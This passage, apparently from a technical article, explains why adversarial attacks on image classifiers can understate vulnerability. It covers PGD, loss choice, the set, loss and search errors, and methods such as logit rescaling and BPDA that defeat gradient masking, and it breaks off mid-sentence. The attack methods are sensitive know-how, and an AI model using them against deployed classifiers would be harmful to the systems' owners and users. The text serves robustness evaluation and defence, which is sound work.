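# Why adversarial attacks underestimate model vulnerability: attacks too weak to find real weaknesses

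## What a robustness test measures and what a failed attack shows

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered, within stated limits, so that a machine learning model gets it wrong. The standard examples involve image classifiers, networks that assign a picture to one of a fixed list of classes. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, took a photograph of a panda and changed its pixel values by about the smallest step that an 8-bit image can record. A network labelled the result a gibbon with 99.3% confidence. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning*, by Mucsányi, Kirchhof and colleagues (2023), reprints the picture. Networks are still nowhere near as robust as human vision after more than a decade of work, according to Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*.

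An evaluator measures a model's robustness by attacking it on a set of test inputs and calculating the share it still classifies correctly, called the robust accuracy. This number depends on the attack as well as the model. If the attack searches badly, it misses weaknesses and the model looks safer than it is. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, describes the field as having a history of publishing defences that were tested against relatively weak attackers and later broken by stronger attacks.

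### The threat model and the perturbation set

No model can be robust against an attacker who may do anything, such as replacing the picture of a panda with one of a gibbon. A robustness test therefore starts from a threat model, which specifies what the attacker wants, knows and may change. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) treats the threat model as part of the defence, because without one a claim of robustness is either impossible to refute or trivially false.

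An attacker may want to cause any error (an untargeted attack) or one particular wrong answer (a targeted attack). A malware author, for example, gains only when the model labels a malicious file as harmless.

The perturbation set contains every altered version of an input that the threat model allows. For images, this is usually every image in which each pixel value is within a limit ε of the original. This set is an ℓ∞ ball, and other ways of measuring distance give other sets. The most common limit for CIFAR-10, a benchmark of small colour photographs in ten classes, is ε = 8/255, which means that a pixel value of 120 on a scale from 0 to 255 can become anything from 112 to 128. These changes are meant to be too small to alter the true class, so any change in the model's answer counts as a mistake.

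The images in the set look almost identical to a person, but there are an enormous number of them. A CIFAR-10 image has 32 × 32 pixels with three colour values each, or 3,072 numbers in all. If each number can take 17 whole values, a single picture has 17 to the power of 3,072 allowed versions, roughly a 1 followed by 3,780 zeros. Nobody can try them all, so every attack on an ordinary network searches only a tiny fraction of the set.

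How an attacker can search for adversarial examples depends on what they know about the model. In a white-box attack, the attacker has the model's architecture and parameters, and can compute how its output changes with each pixel. In a black-box attack, the attacker sees only the model's outputs. In a transfer attack, the attacker builds adversarial examples on another model they control, then tries them on the target. Most real attackers have something closer to black-box access, but Carlini and colleagues recommend white-box tests. Security engineers do not rely on keeping a design secret. A model that withstands every white-box attack also withstands every black-box attack, but the reverse is not true.

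### From an error to a loss that the attack can climb

A classifier with ten classes outputs ten numbers, called logits, and its answer is the class with the largest logit. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities by raising e to the power of each logit and dividing each result by their sum. Cross-entropy, the usual training loss, is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gives to the correct class. The loss is about 0.1 when that probability is 0.9, and about 2.3 when it is 0.1.

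The attacker wants a wrong answer, but checking only whether the answer is wrong doesn't show whether a small change to the image has brought an error closer. Attackers therefore maximise a surrogate loss, a smooth quantity such as cross-entropy that stands in for the error. In a white-box attack, the gradient of this loss with respect to the image gives one number per pixel value. The number's sign shows whether raising or lowering that value increases the loss, and its size shows how strongly a small change affects the loss.

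The fast gradient sign method, which Goodfellow and colleagues introduced, uses the gradient once:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓL(θ, x, y))

Here x is the image, y its correct label, θ the model's parameters and L the loss. The attack moves every pixel value by the full ε, up where the gradient is positive and down where it is negative, then clips the result to the valid pixel range.

It is easiest to see why such a crude step works in a linear model, whose output is a weighted sum of n inputs. If the weights have average size m, moving every input by ε in the direction of its weight's sign changes the output by ε·m·n. For a CIFAR-10 image with pixel values scaled from 0 to 1, moving each value by about 3% of its range changes the output by about 96 times the average weight size. Random noise of the same size changes the output very little because its pushes mostly cancel. If the weights are equal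 in size, the typical change is less than 2 times that size. Random noise is therefore a very poor substitute for an attack. Carlini and colleagues make the same point with a system that fails one time in a billion, where a million random trials have just under a 0.1% chance of finding a failure.

For logistic regression, a simple linear classifier, the single step is the worst possible perturbation. Goodfellow and colleagues trained one to tell handwritten 3s from 7s, and the step raised its error rate from 1.6% to 99% (at a much larger ε, a quarter of the pixel range). But a deep network's loss surface curves, and the gradient at x describes it only near x. The step may overshoot, or follow a modest rise and miss a steeper one that begins slightly further away. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016) notes that the method was designed to be fast rather than optimal.

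Projected gradient descent, or PGD, takes many smaller steps and looks again after each. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made it the standard attack, with the update

xₜ₊₁ = Π( xₜ + α · sign(∇ₓL(θ, xₜ, y)) )

The attack usually starts from a random point in the perturbation set. At each step it computes the gradient at the current image xₜ, moves every pixel value by a step size α, and applies the projection Π, which returns the image to the set. For an ℓ∞ limit the projection is simple clipping. Take the pixel value of 120 again, with α = 2 and a random start at 123. If the gradient keeps pointing up, the value goes to 125, then 127, then 129, which the projection cuts back to 128. If the gradient changes sign on the way because other pixels have moved, the value turns round, which the one-step method has no chance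 to do. (The name says descent although the attack climbs the loss; climbing a loss is the same as descending its negative.)

PGD is also used in the best-known defence, adversarial training, which attacks the network throughout its training and teaches it to label the resulting adversarial examples correctly. Mądry and colleagues write this as two nested optimisation problems, in which the attack makes the loss as large as it can and training looks for the parameters that keep that loss small.

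### One network, six measurements

Mądry and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 network this way and measured its accuracy under several attacks, all with the same limit of 8/255.

| Attack | Accuracy left |
|---|---|
| None | 87.3% |
| Transfer of 7-step PGD from a copy trained on ordinary images | 86.0% |
| Transfer of 7-step PGD from an independently trained copy of the network | 64.2% |
| Fast gradient sign, white-box | 56.1% |
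| PGD with 7 steps, white-box | 50.0% |
| PGD with 20 steps, white-box | 45.8% |

The network and the set of images the attacker may submit are the same in every row. An evaluator who had run only the first transfer attack would have reported that the model was nearly invulnerable. Even just increasing the number of steps from 7 to 20 lowered accuracy by another 4 points.

These figures do not contradict one another, because only a successful attack is conclusive. It produces an image, and anyone can run the model on that image to confirm that the label is wrong, then check that no pixel value has changed by more than ε. This proves that the weakness exists, however crude the search that found it. An attack can fail either because the perturbation set contains no adversarial example for that image or because the search missed one, and the failure alone does not show which.

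The true robust accuracy, as Salvatore and colleagues define it, is the fraction of test images for which no perturbation within the limit causes an error. Every image that meets this condition survives every attack. Some images that do not meet it survive as well, because the attack was not good enough. The survivors thus include all the truly robust images and possibly others, so the measured robust accuracy is an upper bound on the true one for that perturbation set. (Whether the set was the right one to search is a separate source of error, as is the choice of loss.)

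Suppose an evaluator tests a model on 1,000 images. The model classifies 900 correctly before any attack, and the attack succeeds on 400 of those. The remaining 500 give a reported robust accuracy of 50%, while the attack success rate is 400 out of 900, or 44%. Given this result, the true robust accuracy on these images could be anywhere from 0% to 50%.

Suppose a second attack breaks 380 of the 900 images, fewer than the first, but including 50 that the first missed. Together the two attacks have broken 450 images, and robust accuracy falls to 45%. An image counts as broken if any attack breaks it, so each further attack can only lower robust accuracy or leave it unchanged. It would therefore be wrong to average the two attacks' results or to discard the second attack because it is weaker.

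Ordinary test accuracy, by contrast, can err in either direction. The 90% that the model scored before the attack is an estimate from a sample, with a standard error of a little under 1 percentage point. The accuracy on all images of this kind might be 88% or 92%, and the evaluator has no reason to expect one more than the other. A larger sample shrinks the error. Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues (2018) point out in *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks* that test loss is an unbiased estimate of the expected loss, whereas the loss measured under a particular attack is biased downwards from its worst-case value. The 50% in the example also has a sampling error if one wants to generalise beyond the 1,000 images. More images would reduce that error, but the estimate would still be too high if the attack overlooked adversarial examples.

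The public leaderboard RobustBench lists each model's accuracy under AutoAttack, a fixed sequence of four attacks, next to the lowest accuracy that anyone has established. The two figures match for many models, but one model drops from 71.28% to 64.20% and another from 18.50% to 7.40%. The second drop came from one run of a gradient attack and 30 restarts of a random-search attack. These differences can change which model looks best. The model with the highest AutoAttack accuracy falls from 75.28% to 73.10%, behind another model at 73.71%.

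### Who has to show what

How much a failed attack shows depends on how likely it was to succeed if an adversarial example existed. To assess this for PGD, Mądry and colleagues restarted it from 100,000 random points in the perturbation set for each of several images. The final losses clustered tightly, with no outliers, so they conjectured that no attack relying only on gradients would do much better, though they granted that isolated points of higher loss might exist. The conjecture has held up fairly well for their own CIFAR-10 model. RobustBench lists the released version at 44.04% robust accuracy, not far below the 45.8% in the original test. But this evidence concerns only the networks they examined. The same attack may fail on another defence's loss surface, for instance when gradient masking makes the gradients useless although adversarial examples still exist. In *Adversarial Frontiers*,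 Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026) make a similar criticism of AutoAttack, which doesn't measure how close it came to the worst case, so a high score may mean a strong defence or a weak attack.

Zimmermann, Brendel and colleagues (2022), in *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations*, use a comparison with mathematics to explain where the burden of evidence lies. Suppose someone presents a long proof that P ≠ NP, the conjecture that some problems whose solutions a computer can check quickly cannot be solved quickly. A sceptic only needs to find an error in the proof, which leaves the claim unsupported, though it may still be true. Nobody demands that the sceptic refute the claim by producing a fast algorithm for one of the hardest of these problems, which would be extraordinarily difficult.

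To call a model robust is to claim that no adversarial example exists within the allowed perturbation limit. Critics have usually had to produce a working attack to challenge that claim, but Zimmermann and colleagues argue that showing a flaw in the evaluation should be enough. They think a defence should be presumed not robust until shown otherwise, just as a theorem counts as unproved until someone proves it. If a critic shows that the evaluator's attack was too weak to tell a robust model from a vulnerable one, the reported figure is no longer evidence of robustness, even if nobody has yet broken the model.

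The comparison is imperfect because failed attacks, however many there are, can't establish robustness the way a correct proof establishes a theorem. Still, it seems right to put the burden of proof on the evaluator, who chose the attack, its settings and when to stop. Any shortcut in those choices biases the result toward making the model look more robust.

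## Three sources of error: the perturbation set, the loss and the search

An attack can miss a model's weaknesses because its search is weak, because the perturbation set leaves out altered images that would have fooled the model, or because the surrogate loss leads the attack to an image that the model still gets right. *Understanding the Error in Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Xia, Li and colleagues, 2021) gives a separate formula for each of these errors. An evaluator needs to tell them apart because the remedies differ. More restarts won't fix a bad loss, for example, and if the perturbation set excludes the images that would fool the model, the attack can't reach them with any loss.

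### From the ideal risk to the measured risk

Xia and colleagues work with risk, the share of test inputs that the model gets wrong under attack, which is 1 minus robust accuracy. Let err(x′) be 1 if the model mislabels x′ and 0 if it doesn't. They define four risks, each an average over the test inputs x:

- R₁ = average of the largest err(x′) over all x′ in S(x)
- R₂ = average of the largest err(x′) over all x′ in B(x, ε)
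- R₃ = average of err(x′), where x′ maximises the surrogate loss over B(x, ε)
- R₄ = average of err(x′), where x′ is the image that the attack returns

S(x) contains every image that a person would see as the same as x, or nearly the same. R₁ is therefore the quantity evaluators want to know, but nobody can write down S(x). Evaluators replace it with a set they can compute with, usually the ball B(x, ε), which gives R₂. They then replace the yes-or-no error with a surrogate loss, which gives R₃. Finding the exact maximum of that loss is usually impossible, so they use the value that PGD or another method finds, which gives R₄. Evaluators measure only R₄.

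Each replacement has its own error:

- E₁ = R₁ − R₂, the set error
- E₂ = R₂ − R₃, the loss error
- E₃ = R₃ − R₄, the search error

The three add up to R₁ − R₄, the whole gap between the ideal risk and the measured one.

Suppose a model gets 400 of 1,000 images wrong under an attack, and this count is all the evaluator sees. If a perfect search with the same loss would have found 430, the search error is 0.03. If 480 of the images have at least one adversarial example within ε, the loss error is 0.05. If the number rises to 700 when small rotations and other barely visible changes also count, the set error is 0.22.

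Xia and colleagues assume that B(x, ε) lies inside S(x), so the set error cannot be negative. But if ε is very large, the ball may include pictures that look like another class, and the attack then counts as mistakes some answers that a person would agree with.

It isn't always obvious which error a new attack has exposed. Amerehi and Healy (2025), in *Robust Image Classifiers Fail under Shifted Adversarial Perturbations*, took models that withstand AutoAttack and found that they were vulnerable to the much weaker fast gradient sign method when each perturbation was slightly transformed before being added to the image. Amerehi and Healy conclude that defences generalise poorly beyond the threat models they assume, which would make this a set error. Measuring the largest pixel change would show whether it is. If the transformed perturbations exceed the original limit, the error is in the set.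 If they stay within it, the same images were available to AutoAttack, and its losses or its search failed to find them.

Uesato and colleagues had proposed a simpler measure three years earlier. They define a model's obscurity to an attack f as

Obscurity(θ, f) = L(θ) − L̂(θ, f)

where L is the average worst-case loss within a fixed neighbourhood of each input, and L̂ is the average loss on the images that f returns. Both terms use the same neighbourhood, so the set error drops out. Xia and colleagues describe obscurity as similar to their E₃. But L is the true worst case, whatever the attack was trying to maximise, so with the yes-or-no error as the loss, obscurity equals R₂ − R₄, or E₂ + E₃. It covers the loss and the search together.

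### A perfect search that still fails

A small network that Xia and colleagues use as an illustration makes the loss error visible. It takes two numbers, a and b, and calculates a logit for each of three classes:

- class 0: 0.2a + 0.8b
- class 1: 0.9a + 0.4b
- class 2: 0.3a + 0.9b

Suppose the input is (−0.6, 0.5), its true class is 0, and the attacker can move each coordinate by up to 0.1. The perturbation set is then a small square. The table lists the input and two of the square's corners.

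| Point (a, b) | Logits of classes 0, 1 and 2 | Cross-entropy | Model's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| (−0.6, 0.5), the input | 0.28, −0.34, 0.27 | 0.927 | 0 (right) |
| (−0.5, 0.4) | 0.22, −0.29, 0.21 | 0.952 | 0 (right) |
| (−0.5, 0.6) | 0.38, −0.21, 0.39 | 0.942 | 2 (wrong) |

The cross-entropy of a linear classifier is a convex function of the input, so it reaches its maximum over the square at a corner. Of the four corners, (−0.5, 0.4) has the highest cross-entropy, and the model still classifies that point correctly.

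The search finds this point easily. The gradient at the input is about (0.19, −0.05), so one step of the fast gradient sign method raises a by 0.1, lowers b by 0.1 and lands exactly on the peak. PGD also ends up there, because the gradient has the same signs everywhere in the square. The attack fails even though it solves its optimisation problem exactly.

This happens because cross-entropy depends only on the probability of the correct class, not on how the rest is divided among the other classes. Lowering b raises the loss by shifting probability towards class 1, but class 1 can never become the prediction because its logit stays at least 0.51 below that of class 0 throughout the square. Class 2 can overtake class 0, but only if b increases.

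The model answers wrongly wherever a + b is greater than 0, a triangle that covers an eighth of the square. For this input R₂ is 1, because an adversarial example exists, and R₃ is 0, so the loss error is 1. If a single random guess replaces the gradient search, it hits the triangle one time in eight, so R₄ is 1/8 on average. The search error, E₃ = R₃ − R₄, is then −1/8 on average, and it is negative because the random guess does better than a perfect search.

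E₂ + E₃ can't be negative, because an attack that stays within the set can't return more errors than the set contains, so R₄ is at most R₂. In the example, the sum is 1 − 1/8 = 7/8. We therefore can't infer much about how many weaknesses an attack has missed from a small or negative E₃ alone.

*An Alternative Surrogate Loss for PGD-based Adversarial Testing* (Gowal, Uesato and colleagues, 2019) describes a version of PGD that checks every image along the way and keeps any that the model gets wrong, even if the loss later climbs higher elsewhere. If it also checked its random starting points, ten restarts would succeed on the three-class example about 74% of the time just because at least one started in the triangle. Random starts can't be relied on to do this with 3,072 pixel values instead of two coordinates.

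The attack succeeds in this example if it uses the margin loss, which is the largest logit among the wrong classes minus the logit of the correct class. This loss is positive exactly when the model is wrong (ties aside). Here it equals 0.1(a + b) throughout the square, so its gradient is positive in both coordinates. A single step reaches (−0.5, 0.6) and raises the loss from −0.01 to 0.01.

### How common the problem is with real networks

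With two classes, cross-entropy always rises and falls with the margin, so it has no loss error. With three or more, right and wrong answers can have the same loss. If the model is right, the correct class has a probability above 1/K, where K is the number of classes, so the cross-entropy can be anything up to ln K. If the model is wrong, the correct class has a probability of at most one half, so the cross-entropy can be as low as ln 2, or 0.69. With ten classes, an answer with a loss between 0.69 and 2.30 could therefore be right or wrong.

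*Sequential Difference Maximization* (Liu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) compares two altered versions of the same CIFAR-10 image, both within 8/255. In one, the correct class had a probability of 30.3% and no other class had more than 20.2%, so the attack failed with a loss of 1.196. In the other, the correct class had 34.7% but a wrong class had 57.5%, so the attack succeeded with a lower loss of 1.057. This shows that cross-entropy in a real network can be higher for a failed image than for a successful one. It doesn't quite prove a loss error, since the set might contain an image with a still higher loss that the model might get wrong.

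Xia and colleagues found the same pattern when they attacked an adversarially trained network with PGD. Successful attacks generally raised the loss more, but some failed attacks raised it just as much or more. In the ten failures with the largest increases, the probability was spread over several classes, and no wrong class had the highest probability. They call such cases gradient traps and treat them as instances of E₂. But their step size was ε divided by the number of steps, so a pixel value could reach the limit only if its gradient never changed sign. Some of these failures may therefore also have been search errors.

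### Why a higher upper bound need not mean an error

Robey, Pappas and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Training Should Be Cast as a Non-Zero-Sum Game*, give a more general reason for the mismatch. Researchers choose surrogate losses that are upper bounds on the error, so the loss is at least 1 whenever the model is wrong. (Cross-entropy meets this condition with base-2 logarithms.) An upper bound is useful for training because if training pushes it down to 0.1, the error rate can't be above 0.1.

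An attacker maximizes the loss instead, and the guarantee no longer holds, because raising an upper bound on the error need not raise the error itself. The loss can grow while the error remains 0, even if the attack finds the exact maximum of the loss.

Robey and colleagues compare two vectors of class probabilities, with the first class correct. For ten classes and a small gap of 0.01, the first vector is 0.11, 0.09, and 0.10 for each of the other eight classes. The model is barely right, and the cross-entropy is 2.21. The second vector is 0.49, 0.51 and zeros, so the model is wrong, but the cross-entropy is 0.71. An attack that maximizes cross-entropy and can reach both will therefore select the first. Robey and colleagues say that the loss can become arbitrarily large while the error is 0. For cross-entropy, this holds only as the number of classes K grows, because the loss on a correct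 answer never exceeds ln K. But the attack will select the correctly classified vector even with three classes.

Such failures can also occur with larger differences than in the three-class example, where the model was nearly undecided and every relevant difference was 0.01. Robey and colleagues also work through a linear classifier in which the image that maximises cross-entropy leaves the correct class ahead by 0.2, while another image in the same perturbation set puts a wrong class ahead by 0.13.

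Their remedy is to give the attacker and the defender different objectives. The defender still minimises cross-entropy. The attacker takes each wrong class j in turn, searches for the image that maximises the logit of j minus the logit of the correct class, and keeps the image with the largest difference. If that difference is positive, the image is an adversarial example; if it is negative, the perturbation set contains none. The title calls this a non-zero-sum game because the attacker's gain no longer equals the defender's loss.

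This restates the attacker's problem exactly, for any network, so it removes the loss error. The search error remains, because the proof assumes that the attacker has found the largest possible difference, and gradient steps on a deep network don't guarantee that.

*Towards Million-Scale Adversarial Robustness Evaluation With Stronger Individual Attacks* (2024) points out that the margin loss is closely related to cross-entropy. Cross-entropy pushes the correct class down, and a targeted version pulls one chosen wrong class up. Their sum is the logarithm of the ratio of the wrong class's probability to the correct class's, which equals the difference between the two classes' logits. The margin loss therefore includes a pull towards a wrong class that can become the prediction, which plain cross-entropy lacks.

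The margin loss is good for finding errors in one model, but not for ranking models. Suppose model A is right by a margin of 0.01 on each of 100 images, even under the worst perturbation. Model B is wrong by 0.01 on 99 of them and right by 100 on the last. The average worst-case margin loss is −0.01 for A and about −0.99 for B, so B looks better even though it fails on 99 images. Le, Dao and colleagues (2025) prove in *Wasserstein Robust Classification Error* that this can happen with cross-entropy, margin losses and similar losses. They also found pairs of trained CIFAR-10 networks in which the network with the lower cross-entropy made more errors. An evaluator should use the loss to guide the attack, then compare models by their number of errors.

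### The margin loss can still be hard to search

Gowal and colleagues give an example in which the margin loss is highest at a misclassified input, but PGD often misses it. The input is a single number, and the classifier is linear with three classes. Moving the input to the right brings one wrong class's score closer to the correct class's score, but not above it within the limit, while moving it to the left brings the other wrong class's score above it. The margin loss uses whichever wrong class has the higher score, so it has a valley in the middle and a peak at each end, and only the left peak is an error. PGD climbs the side it starts on, so it succeeds half the time from one random start and 75% of the time with two.

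Attacking each wrong class separately avoids the trap. Each logit difference is then a straight line with no valley, so one of the two runs must succeed. Gowal and colleagues repeated the exercise with a million random linear classifiers. When an adversarial example existed, ordinary PGD with two restarts found one in 96.16% of cases, while the class-by-class attack, which they call MultiTargeted, found one every time. Both attacks have zero loss error, so the search accounts for the entire difference.

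On real networks the advantage is smaller and less consistent. Gowal and colleagues gave both attacks the same number of gradient steps and tuned ordinary PGD over several settings, including the loss. On Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 model, with 180,000 steps per image, MultiTargeted reduced accuracy to 44.05% and ordinary PGD reduced it to 44.51%. On their model for MNIST, a benchmark of handwritten digits, with 1.8 million steps per image, MultiTargeted was the weaker attack, reducing accuracy to 88.43% compared with 88.21% for ordinary PGD. The MNIST network behaves less like a linear function near its inputs, and Gowal and colleagues think that many restarts with one loss matter more there than the choice of loss.

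The choice of loss therefore affects the search as well. Xia, Li and Li (2021), in *Tightening the Approximation Error of Adversarial Risk with Auto Loss Function Search*, state that a loss determines both how well its maximum matches an error and how easily a given algorithm can maximize it. They ran 100 steps of PGD on ten adversarially trained models. Switching from cross-entropy to a margin loss lowered measured accuracy on all ten, by 0.04 to 4.85 percentage points. On an eleventh model, the same switch raised measured accuracy from 51.85% to 52.40%, while a loss they had found by automated search lowered it to 50.11%. Since the margin loss has no loss error, PGD's search with it must have missed adversarial examples for at least 2.29% of the images.

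The gap can be much larger. Liu and colleagues attacked a CIFAR-10 network with 1,000 steps each of PGD with cross-entropy and of the C&W attack, which uses a margin loss. With a limit on the largest pixel change, C&W produced the higher error rate, 52.62% against 49.15%. With a limit on Euclidean (ℓ2) distance instead, PGD did better, with 59.63% against 52.31%. *Alternating Objectives Generates Stronger PGD-Based Adversarial Attacks* (2022) also reports that the margin loss was the most reliable on average but sometimes lost to cross-entropy, and that attacks that switched between the two during a run were stronger than attacks with either alone.

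Results from BETA, Robey and colleagues' own attack, confirm that the class-by-class objective works well. With 30 steps per wrong class and no restarts, BETA came within 0.03 to 0.17 points of AutoAttack's robust accuracy on nine leading CIFAR-10 models, in about a fifth of the time. But it never found a lower robust accuracy than AutoAttack, which already includes a targeted attack with a margin-like loss. The small remaining difference is BETA's search error.

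### How far one experiment separates the errors

Xia and colleagues also tried to measure how much each source of error contributes. They trained VGG-16, an older image network, on CIFAR-10 using five forms of adversarial training. They tested each model 660 times, once for every combination of six perturbation sets, 22 losses and five search methods. Three of the sets limit changes to pixel values, measured by the largest change (ℓ∞), the sum of all changes (ℓ1) or the Euclidean distance (ℓ2). The other three limit how far pixels may move. The losses are cross-entropy, the margin loss, and a targeted version of each for every class.

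The table shows the results for a model trained with standard adversarial training, which classified 81.8% of the images correctly before any attack. "All tests together" counts an image as correct only if the model classified it correctly in every test so far.

| Tests included | Number of tests | Strongest single test | All tests together |
|---|---|---|---|
| White-box PGD, cross-entropy, ℓ∞ | 1 | 62.3% | 62.3% |
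| All five search methods | 5 | 62.3% | 61.9% |
| All 22 losses | 110 | 60.9% | 56.5% |
| ℓ1 set added | 220 | 41.9% | 3.5% |
| ℓ2 set added | 330 | 41.9% | 3.5% |
| Shifts of pixel position added | 660 | 25.5% | 0.9% |

The other four defences ended with scores between 0.3% and 0.9%. The model with the highest score against its strongest single test, 30.7%, had the lowest score against all the tests combined.

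I would not rely on any of the three error figures. The search error appears very small (0.4 points), the loss error moderate (5.4 points) and the set error very large. Xia and colleagues read the results roughly this way, though they acknowledge that they may have used too few optimisers.

 The experiment changes more than one thing at each stage.

Only one of the five search methods was a white-box attack. The other four were transfer attacks, which are usually weaker, so the 0.4 points show only that adding four weak attacks found little. Transfer attacks also maximise another model's loss, and even a perfect maximum there may not fool the target. Uesato and colleagues would count this as a flaw in the attack's objective, not its search. Xia and colleagues also chose adversarial training partly because nobody had found gradient masking in it. The gap can be far larger on defences that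 do mask gradients, as Uesato and colleagues found with one whose accuracy fell from 75% to below 10%.

The fall from 61.9% to 56.5% may not all be loss error, because going from one loss to 22 also raised the number of attempts per image from 5 to 110. Each extra loss sends PGD along a different path, much as a restart does. One of the 110 tests was white-box PGD with the margin loss, which has no loss error, so a perfect search with it would have left at most 56.5%. The actual attack left at least 60.9%, because the best single test left 60.9%. Search error therefore accounts for at least 4.4 points of the margin attack's shortfall, eleven times the 0.4 points of search error that the table seems to show. It is unknown how much of the 5.4-point fall comes from cross-entropy having its maximum in the wrong place.

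The drop to 3.5% is too large to be explained by a few missed examples in the ℓ∞ set. Standard adversarial training uses ℓ∞ attacks, so it isn't surprising that the models did badly against another kind of change. But this is set error only if a person would accept the new images as unchanged. Xia and colleagues raised each limit until an undefended network's accuracy fell below 1%. For ℓ1 this gave a limit of 30.5, enough to turn about ten of the image's 1,024 pixels from black to white. They print sample images to show that the changes are hard to see, but they based the limit on a network's behaviour, not on human judgement. A stricter standard for what looks unchanged would make the set error smaller.

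### An order for diagnosis

An evaluator who suspects that a robustness figure is too high can look for each error by changing one thing at a time. The evaluator should keep the model, the test images and the perturbation set fixed until any problems with the loss and the search are corrected, because a weak attack will overstate the model's robustness on every perturbation set.

The loss is the easiest place to start, because using the margin loss removes the loss error with little effort. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020) advises evaluators to check that higher loss values correspond to more successful attacks, and to try different methods of optimising the loss. Running both losses with the same algorithm and the same total number of gradient steps shows how much of the error came from the old loss. For example, the fair comparison for nine targeted runs of 100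 steps is nine restarts of 100 steps with cross-entropy, not a single run. *Evaluating the Evaluators* (2025) lists unequal amounts of computation as a common fault in comparisons of attacks.

Even with equal budgets, a lower accuracy may mean only that the new loss is easier to maximize. Better evidence comes from images on which the cross-entropy attack failed and another attack succeeded within the same perturbation set. For each image, the evaluator can compare the cross-entropy of the two attacks' final versions. If the successful version has the higher value, the cross-entropy attack's search certainly failed to find the maximum. If it has the lower value, as in Liu and colleagues' example, the loss is higher for a correctly classified version than for a misclassified one. The evaluator can then restart the cross-entropy attack from the successful version. In the three-class network,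 the attack moves from (−0.5, 0.6) back to (−0.5, 0.4), where the model is right again. This is strong evidence that the loss is at fault, though in a deep network an undiscovered image with a higher cross-entropy could still be misclassified.

The next test keeps the margin loss and the perturbation set fixed and varies only the search: more steps, more restarts, other step sizes, targeting each wrong class in turn, or a method that doesn't use gradients. If one of these breaks an additional image, the earlier margin attack made a search error on that image, because a perfect search would have broken it. The shape of the loss curve can't replace this test. *Geometry Is Not Robustness* (2026) compared adversarially trained models whose average loss followed visibly similar paths under PGD and found that their robust accuracies differed substantially.

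The evaluator changes the perturbation set last, keeping the loss and the range of search methods that worked best. The step size still needs retuning for each new set, because a setting that suits an ℓ∞ limit may search an ℓ1 set badly. People then judge whether the successful images still show the original class and look unchanged. Images that pass are evidence of set error. The evaluator reports them in a separate figure because they refute the assumption that the original set covered what an attacker would do, but not a claim about the original set itself.

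## How models make adversarial examples hard to find

A gradient attack searches well only if following the gradients raises the loss over the distances the attack moves. In models with gradient masking, following them doesn't reliably raise the loss, even though adversarial examples exist nearby. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) uses the narrower term "obfuscated gradients" for masking that a defence's design makes unavoidable. It describes three kinds: shattered gradients, which are missing or wrong; stochastic gradients, which vary randomly between runs; and vanishing or exploding gradients, which become too small or too large to use because the computation is very long.

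Athalye and colleagues examined nine defences accepted at ICLR 2018, a leading machine learning conference. All nine were presented as robust to white-box attacks, but without a mathematical guarantee. Seven relied on obfuscated gradients, and they broke six of these completely and one partially, within each paper's own threat model. The other two used adversarial training, and their claims held up.

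The attacks below often compute gradients on an altered copy of the model. This is legitimate as long as the attacker tests the resulting images on the original.

### A gradient that rounds to zero

Suppose a two-class model gives the correct class a logit of 3 and the wrong class a logit of 1, a margin of 2. The softmax probabilities are 0.881 and 0.119. The gradient of the cross-entropy with respect to a logit is that class's probability, minus 1 if the class is correct, so the two gradients are −0.119 and 0.119. The attack can raise the loss by lowering the correct class's logit and raising the wrong class's logit.

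Multiplying all the logits by 100 raises the margin to 200 without changing the model's answer on any image. The wrong class's probability falls to about e^−200, or 1.4 × 10^−87. Single precision, a common number format for neural networks, has no positive number below about 1.4 × 10^−45, so the computer stores a zero. The correct class's probability becomes exactly 1, both gradients become exactly 0, and so does the gradient for every pixel. The sign of zero is zero, so PGD leaves the image where it started, and the evaluator counts it as robust. Dividing the logits by 100 before computing the loss restores the gradient, so PGD can change the image again.

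Rounding to zero begins at a margin of about 104, so here it affects images whose original margin was above 1.04. The attack may still succeed on the others, which makes the fault harder to notice. Double precision would fix this example, but not one with a factor of 1,000. Precision already suffers at a margin of about 17, where the correct class's probability rounds to 1 and its share of the gradient disappears. Yu (2025), in *Theoretical Analysis of Relative Errors in Gradient Computations for Adversarial Attacks*, identifies both effects, underflow and rounding, as key causes of overestimated robustness under cross-entropy attacks.

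This happens in real models. *Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks* (2020), which introduced AutoAttack, examined a CIFAR-10 defence whose gradient was zero for almost every pixel value. PGD was ineffective until the logits were divided by a constant. *Exploring Misclassifications of Robust Neural Networks to Enhance Adversarial Attacks* (2021) compared 19 models and singled out four with irregular logits or gradients, on which PGD with cross-entropy overstated robust accuracy by more than 7 points relative to stronger attacks. Training can have a similar effect even when nobody scales the logits on purpose. *Evaluating the Robustness of Geometry-Aware Instance-Reweighted Adversarial Training* (2021) tested a method that gives some training images more weight than others. The method looked robust to ordinary PGD, but rescaling the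 logits during the attack lowered its accuracy.

An attacker can avoid having to guess the right constant by using a loss called MIFPE, which Yu, Feng and colleagues (2026) describe in *Dummy-Aware Weighted Attack (DAWA)*. At every step, MIFPE divides the logits by the current gap between the two largest, so a gap of 200 or of 2 becomes 1. It treats that gap as a constant when computing the gradient. According to Yu and colleagues, 100 iterations with this loss gave results comparable to AutoAttack's 4,900. The margin loss also avoids the problem in this example, because multiplying it by 100 doesn't change the signs of its gradient.

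### Shattered gradients and a stand-in for the backward pass

Many defences try to remove the perturbation by processing the image before classifying it. Suppose the processing rounds each pixel value down to a multiple of 32. Every value from 96 to 127 becomes 96, so a small change to a pixel value of 120 has no effect on the classifier and the gradient is zero. But with ε = 8 the attacker can raise the value to 128, which rounding leaves unchanged. The classifier's input then rises from 96 to 128, four times the change the attacker made.

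The remedy of Athalye and colleagues is called Backward Pass Differentiable Approximation, or BPDA. Let g be the processing step and f the classifier. The attack computes f(g(x)) exactly as the defence does. When it works backwards to find the gradient, it replaces g with a similar function that has a useful slope. If g(x) is close to x, the simplest replacement is the identity, which gives

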